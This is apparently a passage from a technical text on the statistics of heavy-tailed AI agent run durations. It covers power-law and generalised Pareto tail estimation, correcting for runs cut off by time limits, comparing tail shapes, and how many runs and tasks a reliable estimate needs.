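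With a large data set, a goodness-of-fit test can detect departures from a power law that are too small to matter in practice. The sizes of about 226,000 web downloads failed the test with a p-value of 0.00. Such a rejection doesn't show that the tail is light. Clauset and colleagues note that a network engineer who wants to avoid overload may only need to know how heavy the tail is, and the same applies to someone deciding how long an agent may run unattended.

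### Peaks over threshold

The Hill estimator always gives a positive ξ, even if the tail isn't a power law. For exponential durations, with a threshold that only the longest 1% exceed, its α settles near 5.5 as the data grow. The "peaks over threshold" method instead fits the generalised Pareto distribution introduced earlier, and lets the data decide whether ξ is positive, zero or negative. With x for the time by which a run exceeds u, its survival function is

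(1 + ξx/σ)^(−1/ξ).

The easiest way to see why so many distributions end up with this tail is to look at the reciprocal of the hazard, r(t), which is measured in minutes. For a power law, the hazard is α/t, so r(t) = t/α, a straight line with slope 1/α. For an exponential, r(t) is constant. For a distribution with a maximum, r(t) typically falls in a straight line to zero as t approaches the maximum. Belzile and Davison explain that ξ is the slope that r(t) approaches far out in the tail.

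Suppose r(t) is linear above u, so that it equals σ + ξx. The hazard is then 1/(σ + ξx), and its integral from 0 to x is ln(1 + ξx/σ)/ξ. The survival function is e raised to minus this integral, which is exactly the generalised Pareto formula. The formula is a good approximation when r(t) is close to linear over the range of interest.

If the excesses settle into a fixed shape as the threshold rises, raising it further must change only their scale. The generalised Pareto has this property, since moving the threshold from u to v keeps ξ the same and changes the scale from σ to σ + ξ(v − u). *Automated, Efficient, and Practical Extreme Value Analysis with Environmental Applications* (2016) states the formal result that, under general conditions, the generalised Pareto is the only possible non-trivial limit for rescaled excesses. *Functional Peaks-over-threshold Analysis* (2020) gives the condition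 that the longest of n values, suitably rescaled, also has a limiting distribution as n grows.

The slope of r(t) can be far from its limit even at very long durations. A lognormal with σ of 1.3, which fits Anthropic's median and 99.9th percentile for Claude Code, has a limiting ξ of zero, but the slope of its r(t) is 0.36 at the 99th percentile, 0.30 at the 99.9th and 0.22 at the duration that one run in a million exceeds. A fit to the longest 1% of such runs would therefore give a positive ξ and, if extended far enough, predict too many very long runs. Belzile and Davison argue that this matters less than it seems, because in practice the model only has to work at the durations somebody needs to predict, even if it hasn't reached its limit there.

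There is no simple formula for the estimates of ξ and σ, so a computer has to search for the pair with the highest likelihood. For the ten runs, this gives ξ = 0.77 and σ = 12.6 minutes. The large-sample standard error of ξ is (1 + ξ)/√m, or 0.56, compared with 0.32 for the Hill estimate. It is larger because this method doesn't assume a power law, and with only ten runs even the 0.56 is approximate.

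In return, the model can estimate a ξ of zero or below, which the Hill estimator can't. When ξ is negative, the fit also gives an estimate of the maximum duration, u − σ/ξ. For example, if u is 10 minutes, σ is 20 minutes and ξ is −0.25, the maximum is 90 minutes. If the agent's time limit is also 90 minutes, the estimate probably just reflects that limit and is little guide to how long the agent would run without it.

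Adding a constant to every run also leaves the generalised Pareto estimate of ξ unchanged, provided the threshold moves by the same amount. Suppose the log counts five minutes of set-up time in each run, so the ten durations and the threshold all rise by five minutes. The excesses over the threshold, and therefore the estimate of ξ, stay the same. The Hill estimate of α rises from 1.0 to 1.24, even though the agent did the same work.

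Belzile and Davison compared the two methods on 3,311 summer rainfall totals from Padua, Italy. The Hill estimates of ξ were much higher, and the rainfall they predicted for a once-in-a-century day rose steadily as more of the data were included in the fit. The generalised Pareto prediction hardly changed, even though its ξ varied with the threshold. It therefore makes sense to check whether the predicted duration, and not only ξ, is stable across thresholds.

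### Extrapolating to a rare quantile

The purpose of a fit is often to estimate how long the rarest runs last. A share m/n of all runs exceed u, and under a power law the share that exceed a longer duration t is (m/n)·(t/u)^(−α). Setting this equal to a small probability p and solving for t gives

t_p = u·(m/(np))^(1/α).

The generalised Pareto version is u + (σ/ξ)·((m/(np))^ξ − 1).

Suppose the ten runs were the only ones longer than 10 minutes out of n = 1,000. For the duration that one run in ten thousand exceeds, p is 0.0001 and m/(np) is 100. With the unrounded estimate of α, 0.997, the power law gives about 1,016 minutes, or 17 hours, while the generalised Pareto fit gives about nine hours. The longest run in the sample lasted three hours and twenty minutes, so both figures depend on the fitted curve holding well beyond the data.

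The uncertainty in α produces a range far wider than the gap between the two methods. At the ends of the 95% interval, the power law gives 2.5 hours and 106 days, so reporting the single figure of 17 hours without this range would be misleading. The range also widens quickly as p falls, because α enters through an exponent. The upper end is about 32 times the lower end for one run in a thousand, and about 1,000 times for one in ten thousand.

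### A fit to multi-agent systems

Published fits of this kind are still uncommon for AI agents. Venkatesh and Cui (2026), in *Do Agent Societies Develop Intellectual Elites?*, studied about 98,000 runs in which groups of 8 to 512 language-model agents worked together on coding, planning and question-answering tasks. They counted events rather than measuring durations. For example, they counted the later steps, such as revisions, objections and delegated subtasks, that they could trace back to one agent's initial claim. They call this chain of activity a cascade.

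They followed most of the procedure above. They estimated the exponent by maximum likelihood, chose thresholds by the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance, and reported each threshold, the number of observations above it, and bootstrap intervals. The density exponents for their five measures range from 2.16 to 2.71, so the survival exponents range from 1.16 to 1.71. For total cascade size, the threshold was 8 events, about 123,000 cascades were above it, and the survival exponent was 1.22.

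Venkatesh and Cui found that likelihood ratios favoured a truncated power law (a power law multiplied by an exponential decay) over both a lognormal and a pure power law. They say that it also fits better than an exponential, but their tables contain no figures for that comparison. They don't mention the Weibull.

Extrapolation has to account for the truncation. With p = 1/n, the quantile formula becomes u·m^(1/α), which gives the typical largest value in the sample. For total cascade size, a pure power law would predict a largest cascade of more than 100,000 events, but the largest one observed had 1,320. Each run stopped after 20 steps, so the cascades had little room to grow further. The exponent of 1.22 therefore describes medium-sized cascades and shouldn't be used to predict the largest ones.

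It is less clear that the truncated power law fits well. Venkatesh and Cui report Kolmogorov–Smirnov distances of 0.035 to 0.051 and call them low, but give no p-value from simulation. For 123,000 independent values drawn from the fitted distribution, the distance would rarely exceed 0.003. Cascades from the same run or task are not independent, which would allow a larger distance, but testing whether 0.035 is acceptable would require a simulation that keeps those groups together.

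The fitted decay also looks too fast, possibly because the fit combines groups of very different sizes, each with its own cut-off. With the decay scale of 57 events fitted for the main model, GPT-4o-mini, a cascade of 1,320 events should be practically impossible even among 123,000 cascades. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance would barely be affected by this mismatch, because both curves are close to zero at the far end of the tail.

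## Allowing for time limits and testing other tail shapes

The fits so far assumed that every run ended on its own, but the harness usually stops an agent that has used up a budget. In *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* (2026), for example, each run could use at most 2 million tokens and two hours, and each agent could take at most 200 steps.

### Correcting α for runs that hit a limit

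Maximum likelihood can use the minimum duration that a cut-off run provides. A run that finished at time t contributes the density αu^α/t^(α+1), as before. A run cut off at time t contributes the probability of lasting longer than t, which is (t/u)^(−α). If d of the m runs above the threshold finished on their own, the logarithm of the likelihood is d·ln α − α·Σ ln(t_i/u), plus terms that don't depend on α. It is largest when

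α = d / Σ ln(t_i/u),

where the sum includes all m runs, with each cut-off run entered at the time it stopped. The only change from the basic estimator is that the numerator counts completed runs instead of all runs.

Suppose the ten runs from the earlier example had a limit of 100 minutes. The 200-minute run would stop at 100, and the sum of the logarithms would fall from 10.03 to 9.34. The corrected estimate is 9/9.34, or 0.96, close to the 1.00 found without a limit. Counting the capped run as finished gives 10/9.34, or 1.07. Dropping the run also removes its logarithm from the sum, which gives 9/7.04, or 1.28, and makes the tail look too light. A limit of 25 minutes would stop four of the ten runs and make the errors from both mistakes much larger.

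| Treatment of cut-off runs | α with a 100-minute limit | α with a 25-minute limit |
|---|---|---|
| Corrected estimator | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Counted as finished at the limit | 1.07 | 1.61 |
| Dropped | 1.28 | 2.34 |

The errors grow when the analyst extrapolates to rarer, longer runs. If the ten runs were the longest of 1,000, the estimated duration that one run in 10,000 exceeds would be about 20 hours if the analyst corrects for the 100-minute limit, 12 hours if the analyst counts the capped run as finished, and 6 hours if the analyst drops it.

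Einmahl, Fils-Villetard and Guillou (2008), in *Statistics of extremes under random censoring*, derive the same correction differently. They divide the ordinary Hill estimate of ξ by the share of the longest observations that are complete. They also show that collecting more data does not fix an uncorrected estimate. If durations have tail exponent α and cutoff times have their own tail exponent, the uncorrected estimate of α approaches the sum of the two. With exponents of 1.5 and 1, for example, it would approach 2.5, and an analyst would wrongly conclude that the variance is finite. They applied the correction to Australian data on 2,754 men diagnosed with AIDS, 1,708 of whom had died by the end of follow-up. It changed their estimate of the survival time that one man in a thousand would exceed, and the difference was about ten years.

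The standard error of the corrected estimate is about α/√d, where d is the number of completed runs. For the ten runs, the standard error is 0.32 with the 100-minute limit and 0.39 with the 25-minute limit.

The other steps of the fit must also account for time limits. When runs are cut off at different times, rank divided by n no longer estimates the survival function. The standard replacement is the Kaplan–Meier curve, which starts at 1 and drops each time a run finishes. If 50 runs are still going just before one of them finishes, the curve falls to 49/50 of its previous height. A run that is later cut off counts as still going until then. The height of this curve at u replaces m/n in the extrapolation formula. The artificial data sets in the goodness-of-fit test should have the same time limits as the real data.

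The generalised Pareto fit can use cut-off runs in the same way. For the ten runs with a 100-minute limit, the estimate of ξ is then 0.87 instead of 0.77. But Janotti, Pedroso de Lima and Henriques-Rodrigues (2026) warn in *Intensity-Based Estimation of Extreme Value Models for Highly Censored Data* that estimates of ξ can become numerically unstable when a large share of the data is censored.

### Runs missing from the log

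If the harness deletes the runs that reach the limit, the data are truncated rather than censored. The analyst doesn't know how many runs are missing, but the fit can still allow for them if the limit L is known. Baró and Vives fit a power law bounded below and above, here by u and L. In terms of α, their estimate is the value at which the average of ln(t/u) equals 1/α − ln(L/u)/((L/u)^α − 1).

For the nine runs shorter than 100 minutes, this gives 0.89 instead of the 1.28 above. The standard error is 0.55, compared with 0.32 when the log keeps the tenth run and marks it as cut off. Keeping and marking that one run would therefore have reduced the standard error by more than doubling the number of runs would.

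In simulations by Baró and Vives, using the largest remaining value in place of an unknown limit made the estimated exponent too small in small samples, although the error was negligible with 10,000 values or more. For the nine runs, using the longest remaining run, 70 minutes, as the limit gives an α of only 0.62.

### What a fixed limit hides

With a fixed time limit, no number of runs can show how durations are distributed beyond it. Einmahl and colleagues describe estimation as impossible when a heavy tail is combined with a bounded censoring time. The corrected estimator can estimate α only by assuming that durations between u and the limit already follow the power law. Using that α beyond the limit also requires assuming that the same power law continues there.

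A test of coding models shows how this can go wrong. In *GVS5H* (2026), Qwen3.8-27B made 500 single-call attempts at coding tasks, with a limit of 250,000 output tokens. Of these, 150 reached 128,000 tokens, and 124 of those reached the limit. The two-percentile formula gives an α of about 0.28. If α were 1.5, only about 55 of the 150 would have reached the limit. Many of the responses that reached it may have been stuck in loops and would never have ended.

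Medical statisticians have a similar problem with patients who will never relapse, and Janotti and colleagues describe models that treat these patients as a separate group. The same approach for agents would estimate the share of runs that never finish and fit a tail only to the rest. When most of the runs that reach one time limit also reach a limit twice as long, reading a few of them is a better next step than reporting a very small α.

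Limits also affect some models more than others. GPT-5.6-Terra didn't reach 128,000 tokens in any of its 500 attempts. Comparing average recorded lengths under that limit would understate the difference between the two models, because the limit shortens only the other model's responses.

### When stopping depends on how a run is going

The correction assumes that the time at which a run is cut off is unrelated to how much longer it would have lasted. For example, runs cut off at 30 minutes should have had the same distribution of remaining time as runs that continued past 30 minutes. When this assumption is false, the censoring is called informative.

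Raghu, Pandey and Pandey (2026), in *Proper Scoring Rules for Agentic Uncertainty Quantification*, apply this distinction to AI agents. They require that, among runs of the same task, the time at which a run is stopped be independent of when its outcome would have been settled. Fixed step and compute budgets meet this condition, but a monitor that stops runs because they look likely to fail does not. *Continue or Restart?* (2026) studies monitors of this sort, which check a coding agent after a set number of tokens, such as 20,000, and decide whether it should continue.

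The words "of the same task" matter when harder tasks get larger budgets. The limit may not bias the estimate within each task, but in the pooled data, longer limits occur with longer runs. The analyst then has to make the correction separately for groups of tasks with similar limits.

Even a fixed budget can be informative if its unit differs from the unit of duration. Suppose a harness stops every run at 2 million tokens and the analyst measures clock time. Runs that generate tokens quickly will stop earlier than runs that spend hours waiting for tests, so the runs stopped early are not a random selection of those in progress. The analyst can avoid this problem by measuring duration in the unit of the limit that stops runs most often.

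Interruptions by users are the hardest case. A user who stops an agent because it seems stuck is probably removing a run that would have lasted longer than others of the same age, so even the corrected α will be too high. Stopping an agent because it has already produced what was needed may make α too low. An analyst usually can't determine the size of either error from the log, but can calculate bounds.

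In the example of ten runs with a 100-minute limit, suppose that users had stopped the runs recorded at 42 and 70 minutes. If the interruptions were unrelated to the remaining time, α is 7/9.34, or 0.75. It rises to 0.96 if both runs were about to finish, and falls to 0.66 if both would have continued to the limit. Without evidence for one of these assumptions, it is better to report the range from 0.66 to 0.96 than to choose a single value. Letting a random sample of flagged runs continue, if that is safe, would show which assumption is closer to the truth.

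An agent that gives up or asks for help has finished its run, so its early ending should not count as censoring. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026), a study of coding agents with a budget of 80 steps, records these voluntary endings separately from those the harness imposed. Interruptions should count as endings when estimating how long agents work under normal supervision, but as censoring when estimating how long the same agents would work if nobody intervened.

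### Comparing a power law with other shapes

After allowing for time limits, the analyst can test whether another curve fits the tail better. The usual candidates are the lognormal, the Weibull and the power law with cut-off, also called the truncated power law, which Venkatesh and Cui fitted. The truncated power law is a power law multiplied by e^(−λt), so it behaves much like a power law up to durations of around 1/λ and falls exponentially beyond that.

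The standard method is a likelihood-ratio test. The analyst fits both curves to the same runs above the same threshold u, rescaling each density so that it integrates to 1 above u. For each run, the analyst subtracts the logarithm of the second density from the logarithm of the first, using survival functions instead of densities if the run was cut off. The sum of these differences, R, is positive if the first curve fits better and negative if the second does.

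R can be positive by chance, so the test needs a measure of R's uncertainty. If s is the standard deviation of the individual differences, R/(s√m) approximately follows a standard bell curve when neither shape is closer to the truth. The p-value is the probability, in that case, of a value at least as far from zero as the observed one, in either direction. Clauset and colleagues trust the sign of R if p is below 0.1 and otherwise call the comparison undecided.

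For the original ten runs without a limit, comparing the power law with an exponential gives R = 2.08, so the data are about eight times as probable under the power law. But s is 0.66, which makes R/(s√m) about 1.0 and p about 0.32. Ten runs are too few to distinguish even these two very different shapes.

The power law with cut-off needs a different test because it includes the pure power law as the special case λ = 0, so its best fit can never be worse. The test is whether the fit improves by more than chance would produce. For large samples, twice the gain in log-likelihood due to chance follows a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom, so a gain of about 1.35 corresponds to p = 0.1.

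Accounting for time limits has to come before comparing tail shapes. If an analyst counts capped runs as finished, the observed survival function drops abruptly at the limit, and the cut-off curve can fit best for that reason alone. A cut-off is more convincing if something other than the harness could cause it. In *Power-law distributions in binned empirical data* (Virkar and Clauset, 2012), the cut-off form fits hurricane wind speeds better than a pure power law, which is plausible because the size of the Earth and the energy available from the ocean limit a storm.

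The curve that fits best in a comparison can still fit badly, as *Power-law size distributions in geoscience revisited* (2018) points out. For example, the power law fit the web download data better than the lognormal, the Weibull and the exponential did, but it still failed Clauset and colleagues' goodness-of-fit test.

### Why moderate samples often cannot decide

Clauset and colleagues ran these comparisons on their 24 data sets. They could rule out the exponential for most of them, but the lognormal only for the web downloads. For the 580 largest American cities and towns, the power law fit clearly better than the exponential, while the comparison with the lognormal gave a p-value of 0.93.

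A lognormal can look like a power law whose exponent changes slowly. In very large samples from the lognormal that matches Anthropic's two percentiles for Claude Code, the Hill estimator would give an α of about 2.2 above the 99th percentile and 2.7 above the 99.9th. A true power law would give the same α above both. But in a sample of 10,000 runs, only 100 lie above the 99th percentile and ten above the 99.9th, so the standard errors are about 0.2 and 0.9, which are too large to detect the rise from 2.2 to 2.7.

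The test also needs far more data to identify a power law than to reject one. Virkar and Clauset simulated binned data and found that the test needed about 20,000 values to reliably favour a true power law over a lognormal, but 200 or fewer to reject the power law when the data came from a lognormal. One reason is that a lognormal with a large σ can closely approximate a power law, while a power law has no parameter that can reproduce the lognormal's bend. As the geoscience paper notes, the power law is formally a limiting case of the lognormal above a threshold.

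Because of that relationship, comparing the standard deviation of ln(t/u) with its mean is a simple check on the tail's shape. The two are equal under a power law, where ln(t/u) is exponential, but the standard deviation is smaller under a lognormal above a threshold. For the ten runs, the standard deviation is 0.86 times the mean, close to the 0.9 or so that ten draws from a true power law typically give. The check needs no fitted parameters, but according to the geoscience paper, its result can switch back and forth as the threshold moves.

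Coarse recording makes the problem worse. One of Virkar and Clauset's data sets covers 11,769 hospital patients but puts every stay from 16 to 365 days into a single bin. The test could not distinguish the power law even from an exponential. Agent logs that group all runs "over 30 minutes" would have the same weakness.

Different shapes seem to fit different quantities in language models. *Scheduling LLM Inference with Uncertainty-Aware Output Length Predictions* (2026) reports an experiment in which 1,000 chatbot prompts were each answered 100 times. A lognormal distribution of answer lengths passed a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test for 60% of the prompts, a Weibull for 19% and an exponential for 11%. The log-t distribution did best, passing for 93%. It assumes that the logarithm of the length follows Student's t, a bell-shaped curve with heavier tails than the normal distribution. *FineServe* (2026),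 a study of requests to language models, found that a lognormal described input lengths better than a power law did, and that output lengths had a thinner tail.

These are lengths of single messages, so they don't establish the shape of the distribution for whole agent runs. The log-t result also shows why a good overall fit is not enough for extrapolation. The survival function of a log-t falls only as a power of ln t, which is slower than any power law, and its mean is infinite. The scheduling paper's theory assumes that the chance of stopping varies between responses, and it predicts an ordinary power law instead. A hundred responses per prompt can show that the log-t fits the bulk of the data, but they contain almost no information about lengths that only one response in a million exceeds.

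### The cost of choosing the wrong shape

The next table gives the durations that three shapes predict for Claude Code. All three pass through the 45-second median and the 45-minute 99.9th percentile, and the power law starts at the median.

| Share of runs lasting longer | Weibull (β = 0.56) | Lognormal (σ = 1.32) | Power law (α = 1.52) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 22 minutes | 16 minutes | 10 minutes |
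| 1 in 1,000 | 45 minutes | 45 minutes | 45 minutes |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1.3 hours | 1.7 hours | 3.4 hours |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 2.6 hours | 7 hours | 71 hours |

The duration exceeded by one run in a million is ten times as long under the power law as under the lognormal. The two differ even more on how often a run lasts longer than a day. On a service with a million runs a day, the power law implies about five such runs every day, while the lognormal implies about one every six months. An operator who trusted the lognormal might not build a procedure for day-long runs, and if the power law were right, several would go unsupervised each day.

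Clauset and colleagues warn about this situation, in which two curves can be indistinguishable within the range of the data and still lead to enormously different predictions beyond it. When the test is inconclusive, it is better to report the prediction from every shape that the data allow, each with its own uncertainty, than to choose the curve with the slightly higher likelihood. The shape matters only if these predictions lead to different decisions, in which case the operator can plan for the heavier tail or collect more long runs.

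The shape also matters little for quantiles well inside the data. The three predictions for the 99th percentile in the first row of the table differ by more than a factor of two only because each curve was drawn through two published numbers. Someone with the durations of 100,000 runs has 1,000 of them above the 99th percentile and can read that percentile from the sorted list without a model.

If 1% of runs reach a two-hour time limit, the 99.9th percentile of duration is unobserved, even in a sample of ten million runs, and any estimate of it depends on the assumed tail shape. Raising the limit for a random sample of runs would let us observe more of the tail and rely less on that assumption.

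## How many runs a tail estimate needs

The number of runs needed depends on the quantity being estimated. A log of 2,000 runs can be enough to estimate α to within about 20%, but the duration exceeded by one run in 100,000 can still be uncertain by a factor of three.

### Precision depends on the number of long runs

The standard error of α is about α/√m, where m is the number of exceedances (runs longer than the threshold u). It depends on m, not on the total number of runs n. A 95% interval extends about 1.96α/√m on either side, so limiting that distance to a fraction e of α takes m = (1.96/e)² exceedances.

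| 95% interval for α | Exceedances | Total runs if the tail is the longest 5% | Total runs if it is the longest 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| ±20% | 96 | 1,920 | 9,600 |
| ±10% | 384 | 7,680 | 38,400 |
| ±5% | 1,537 | 30,700 | 153,700 |

A 20% error in α makes a large difference. Around an α of 1.5, it means a range of 1.2 to 1.8. Under a pure power law, the longest 1% of runs would take 46% of all running time at an α of 1.2 and 13% at 1.8. If a time limit cuts some runs off, only runs that pass the threshold and finish count towards the 96.

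Clauset and colleagues suggest about 50 tail observations as a rule of thumb, which they say gives exponents accurate to about 1%. The 1% refers to bias, the error that remains after averaging over many data sets. A single estimate from 50 tail observations still has a 95% interval of about ±28%.

These figures also assume that the tail follows a power law and that the analyst knows where it starts. Clauset and colleagues needed about 1,000 observations in the tail to locate the threshold well, though they deliberately chose a difficult test case. With 100 observations or fewer, their goodness-of-fit test typically failed to reject a power law even when the data came from a lognormal or an exponential. Fitting a generalised Pareto distribution also takes more data. The standard error of its ξ estimate is (1 + ξ)/√m, so estimating ξ to within 20% when α is 1.5 takes about 600 exceedances,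 against 96 for the Hill estimator.

### The error of an extrapolated duration

The power law's estimate of the duration that a share p of runs exceed is u·(m/(np))^(1/α). Its logarithm is ln u plus (1/α)·ln(m/(np)). The standard error of 1/α is about 1/(α√m), so the logarithm of the estimate has a standard error of

ln(m/(np)) / (α√m).

An error added to the logarithm of a duration multiplies the duration by a factor. *The coupling method in extreme value theory* (2019) derives the resulting 95% interval, which runs from the estimate divided by F to the estimate multiplied by F, where F is e raised to the power of 1.96 times the standard error of the logarithm.

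Suppose n is 2,000, m is 100 and α is 1.5, and the analyst wants the duration that one run in 100,000 exceeds. Then m/(np) is 5,000, its logarithm is 8.52, and the standard error is 8.52/(1.5 × 10), or 0.57. F is e^1.11, or about 3. With a threshold of 10 minutes, the estimate is 49 hours and the interval is 16 hours to about six days. Another sample would have slightly more or fewer runs above 10 minutes, but this uncertainty adds less than 1% to the standard error.

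| Share of runs lasting longer | F with 100 exceedances | F with 400 | F with 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1.7 | 1.3 | 1.2 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 2.3 | 1.5 | 1.3 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 3.0 | 1.7 | 1.4 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 4.1 | 2.0 | 1.6 |

The table uses α = 1.5 and treats the longest 5% of runs as the tail. Each time the event becomes ten times rarer, F is multiplied by the same amount, about 1.35 with 100 exceedances. The *coupling method* paper notes that the interval is accurate only while ln(m/(np)) is small compared with √m. There is no sharp point at which extrapolation fails. For one run in 100,000 with 100 exceedances, the logarithm is 8.5 and √m is 10, so the factor of three is approximate.

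*Weighted and Truncated Tail Index Estimation under Random Censoring* (2026) extends the calculation to data that includes runs stopped before they finished. In the simplest version of its formula, the number of completed exceedances replaces m in the standard error. If 40 of the 100 exceedances had hit a time limit, F would rise from 3.0 to about 4.2.

The interval covers only sampling error, and more runs don't help if the shape is wrong. For example, under the lognormal that matches Anthropic's median and 99.9th percentile for Claude Code, one run in 100,000 lasts longer than about 3.6 hours. A power law fitted to the longest 5% of a very large sample would put that duration at 12.3 hours. With 100,000 runs, the 95% interval would be narrow, at about 11 to 14 hours, but would exclude the correct value. Fitting only the longest 0.5% of the same runs would give 5.1 hours, with an interval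 of about 4.1 to 6.4, which is still too high but much closer. It is therefore better to use some of a larger sample to raise the threshold than to use all of it to narrow the interval.

*On Uniform Confidence Intervals for the Tail Index and the Extreme Quantile* (2022) widens the interval to allow for this kind of error. It adds a term for the largest bias that a tail could cause if its departure from a power law stays within a limit set by the analyst. The paper offers a rule of thumb for setting this limit. Its intervals hold across a range of thresholds at once, but they can still miss the true value if the tail departs from a power law by more than the limit.

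### Why averages converge slowly

The average duration determines the total computing cost, and it is often harder to estimate than α. If the variance is finite, the error of an average over n runs eventually shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, so halving it takes four times as many runs. For a power law with α between 1 and 2, the error shrinks more slowly, in proportion to n^(−(1−1/α)).

The error shrinks more slowly because of the longest run. The length of the longest of n runs grows in proportion to n^(1/α), and 1/n of that length goes into the average, so its contribution shrinks in proportion to n^(1/α)/n, the same rate as the error. Even in large samples, the main source of error is whether the sample happens to contain an unusually long run. Halving the error takes 2^(α/(α−1)) times as many runs, which is 8 times at α = 1.5 and 64 times at α = 1.2.

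Lugosi and Mendelson (2019), in *Mean estimation and regression under heavy-tailed distributions*, review a proof that no method of estimating the mean can beat essentially this rate for every distribution with equally heavy tails. (Their α is the order of the highest finite moment minus one, so it corresponds to the tail exponent minus one.) They recommend the median of means, which splits the data into blocks, averages each block and takes the median of those averages. For 95% confidence, their theorem uses 30 blocks. One enormous run can then distort only one block, which makes very large errors much less likely. But when only the upper tail is long, most block averages fall below the true mean, so the median of means tends to understate total cost.

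A time limit makes the variance of run durations finite, so the error in their average eventually shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of runs. But if only one run in 10,000 reaches the limit, a sample of 1,000 will probably contain none of those runs, and its average will behave much as it would without a limit.

### Taleb's metric

The rates above describe large samples. Taleb (2018), in *How Much Data Do You Need?*, proposes a measure, κ, of how much averaging helps at a particular sample size. It uses M(n), the average absolute distance between the sum of n values and the sum's expected value. Starting from a single value, the definition is

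κ = 2 − ln n / ln(M(n)/M(1)).

For a bell curve, M(n) grows in proportion to √n and κ is 0. If κ were 1, M(n) would grow in proportion to n, and averaging more runs would not make the average more stable. As a rough guide, Taleb considers the usual bell-curve confidence intervals unreliable when κ is above 0.15.

Taleb converts κ into a sample size with the approximation n = g^(1/(1−κ)), where g is the number of bell-curve observations to match and κ is the value for a sum of two observations. By this formula, matching 30 bell-curve observations takes 543 observations from a power law with α = 3, or 120 from a Student's t distribution with the same exponent.

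Both figures are too high, because the formula doesn't follow from the definition. If M(n) grows as n^(1/(2−κ)), the error of the average shrinks as n^(−(1−κ)/(2−κ)). Setting this equal to g^(−1/2) gives n = g^((2−κ)/(2−2κ)), where κ must be the value for n observations. The power law then needs about 60 observations and Student's t about 44. The next table applies the definition to other distributions, using Taleb's values of κ for the power laws.

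| Distribution | κ for a sum of 100 | Runs that match 30 from a bell curve |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential | 0.07 | 36 |
| Power law, α = 3 | 0.28 | about 60 |
| Power law, α = 2 | 0.45 | about 120 |
| Power law, α = 1.5 | 0.63 | about 500 |

Taleb's formula would give more than 200,000 for the last row. The corrected figures still support the paper's main point that a finite variance doesn't make a distribution behave like a bell curve. At α = 3 the variance is finite, but the average needs about twice as many observations. "Match" means the same error relative to the typical deviation of a single run, so these figures don't give the error in minutes.

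If the tail is a power law, an analyst can estimate the mean from fewer runs by estimating α and inserting it into the formula for the mean, αu/(α − 1). The relative standard error is then about 1/((α − 1)√m), so four times as many exceedances halve it, even when the variance is infinite. With 1,000 runs from a pure power law, the error is about 6% at α = 1.5 and 16% at α = 1.2. Taleb's *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* (2020) compares this estimate with the sample average in simulations with α = 1.2 and samples of 100 and 1,000. The estimate based on α followed the true mean more reliably, while the sample average tended to be too low.

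For real logs, the analyst can average the short runs directly and use the formula only for those above u. The estimated mean then depends on runs far longer than any in the data, and if the estimated α is 1 or below, the formula gives no finite mean. If the true α is 1.2, about 140 runs above u are needed for the 95% interval for α to typically exclude 1.

### Repeated runs of the same task

All of these formulas assume independent runs. Testers often run each task several times, and two runs of the same task usually resemble each other more than runs of different tasks. If there are r runs per task and the correlation between two runs of one task is ρ, the variance of an average is

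1 + (r − 1)ρ

times what it would be with the same number of independent runs. Statisticians call this the design effect. Dividing the number of runs by it gives the effective number of independent runs.

Suppose a tester runs 200 tasks ten times each and ρ is 0.5. The design effect is 5.5, so the 2,000 runs are equivalent to about 364 independent ones. Running each task 20 times would raise this only to 381, and more repeats could never raise it past 400, the number of tasks divided by ρ. Doubling the number of tasks and still running each ten times would raise it to 727.

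*Code-Anchored Review Feedback Improves Correctness and Lowers Hosted Editing Cost* (Lamberti, 2026) tested seven models on 36 coding tasks, running each model 13 times per task with each of two feedback formats. If the correlation between runs of the same task (ρ) were 0.5, the 468 runs per model and format would give as much information as about 67 independent runs. The comparison between formats is more precise than it would be with 67 independent runs per format, because both formats were tested on the same tasks and much of the variation in task difficulty cancels out.

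In *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025) measured ρ for success rather than duration. They tested AI systems that could search the web on questions from two benchmarks, usually running each question 64 times. ρ ranged from 0.30 to 0.77 on GAIA, which tests reasoning and tool use, and from 0.50 to 0.71 on FRAMES, which tests retrieval from several documents. At the lowest GAIA value, 200 tasks run ten times each would be equivalent to 535 independent runs, and at the highest, to 251.

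They conclude that a fixed number of runs should be spread over as many tasks as possible. In their example, where results vary much more between tasks than between repeated runs of the same task, 100 tasks with four runs each give a standard error 68% lower than ten tasks with 40 runs each. However, the confidence interval they recommend earlier in the paper treats every run as independent. With 64 runs per question and ρ = 0.5, that interval would be almost six times too narrow for generalising beyond the questions tested.

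The advice to use more tasks also leaves out the cost of creating them. If a new task costs C times as much as a run, the best number of runs per task is √(C(1 − ρ)/ρ). For example, if ρ = 0.5 and a new task costs as much as 25 runs, each task should be run five times.

Durations probably have a substantial ρ as well. Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, ran eight models four times on each of 500 coding tasks and counted tokens. For a given model and task, the run with the most tokens used about twice as many as the run with the fewest on average, and up to 30 times as many in extreme cases. Average use also varied greatly between tasks, with a gap of about seven million tokens between the highest and the lowest. The tasks with the highest average use varied most from run to run, so a correlation measured across all tasks may not hold among the longest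 runs.

For α, the design effect depends on how many exceedances each task contributes, because the estimate doesn't use runs shorter than u. If exceedances come in groups of five from the same task, and their values of ln(t/u) have a correlation of 0.5, the design effect is 3. An interval of ±20% then takes 288 exceedances, from about 58 tasks, instead of the 96 exceedances it would take if they were independent.

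Clustered standard errors don't require assuming a single ρ. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends them for benchmarks with groups of related questions. If the scores in a group are perfectly correlated, the group counts as one observation. If they are uncorrelated, the usual formula applies, and partial correlation falls in between. To use the method for α, the analyst subtracts the average ln(t/u) from each exceedance's ln(t/u), adds up the differences within each task, squares each task's total and sums the squares. The square root of that sum, divided by m, is the standard error of the average ln(t/u). Dividing this standard error by the average gives the relative standard error of α. This error estimate is unreliable when there are few tasks in the tail.

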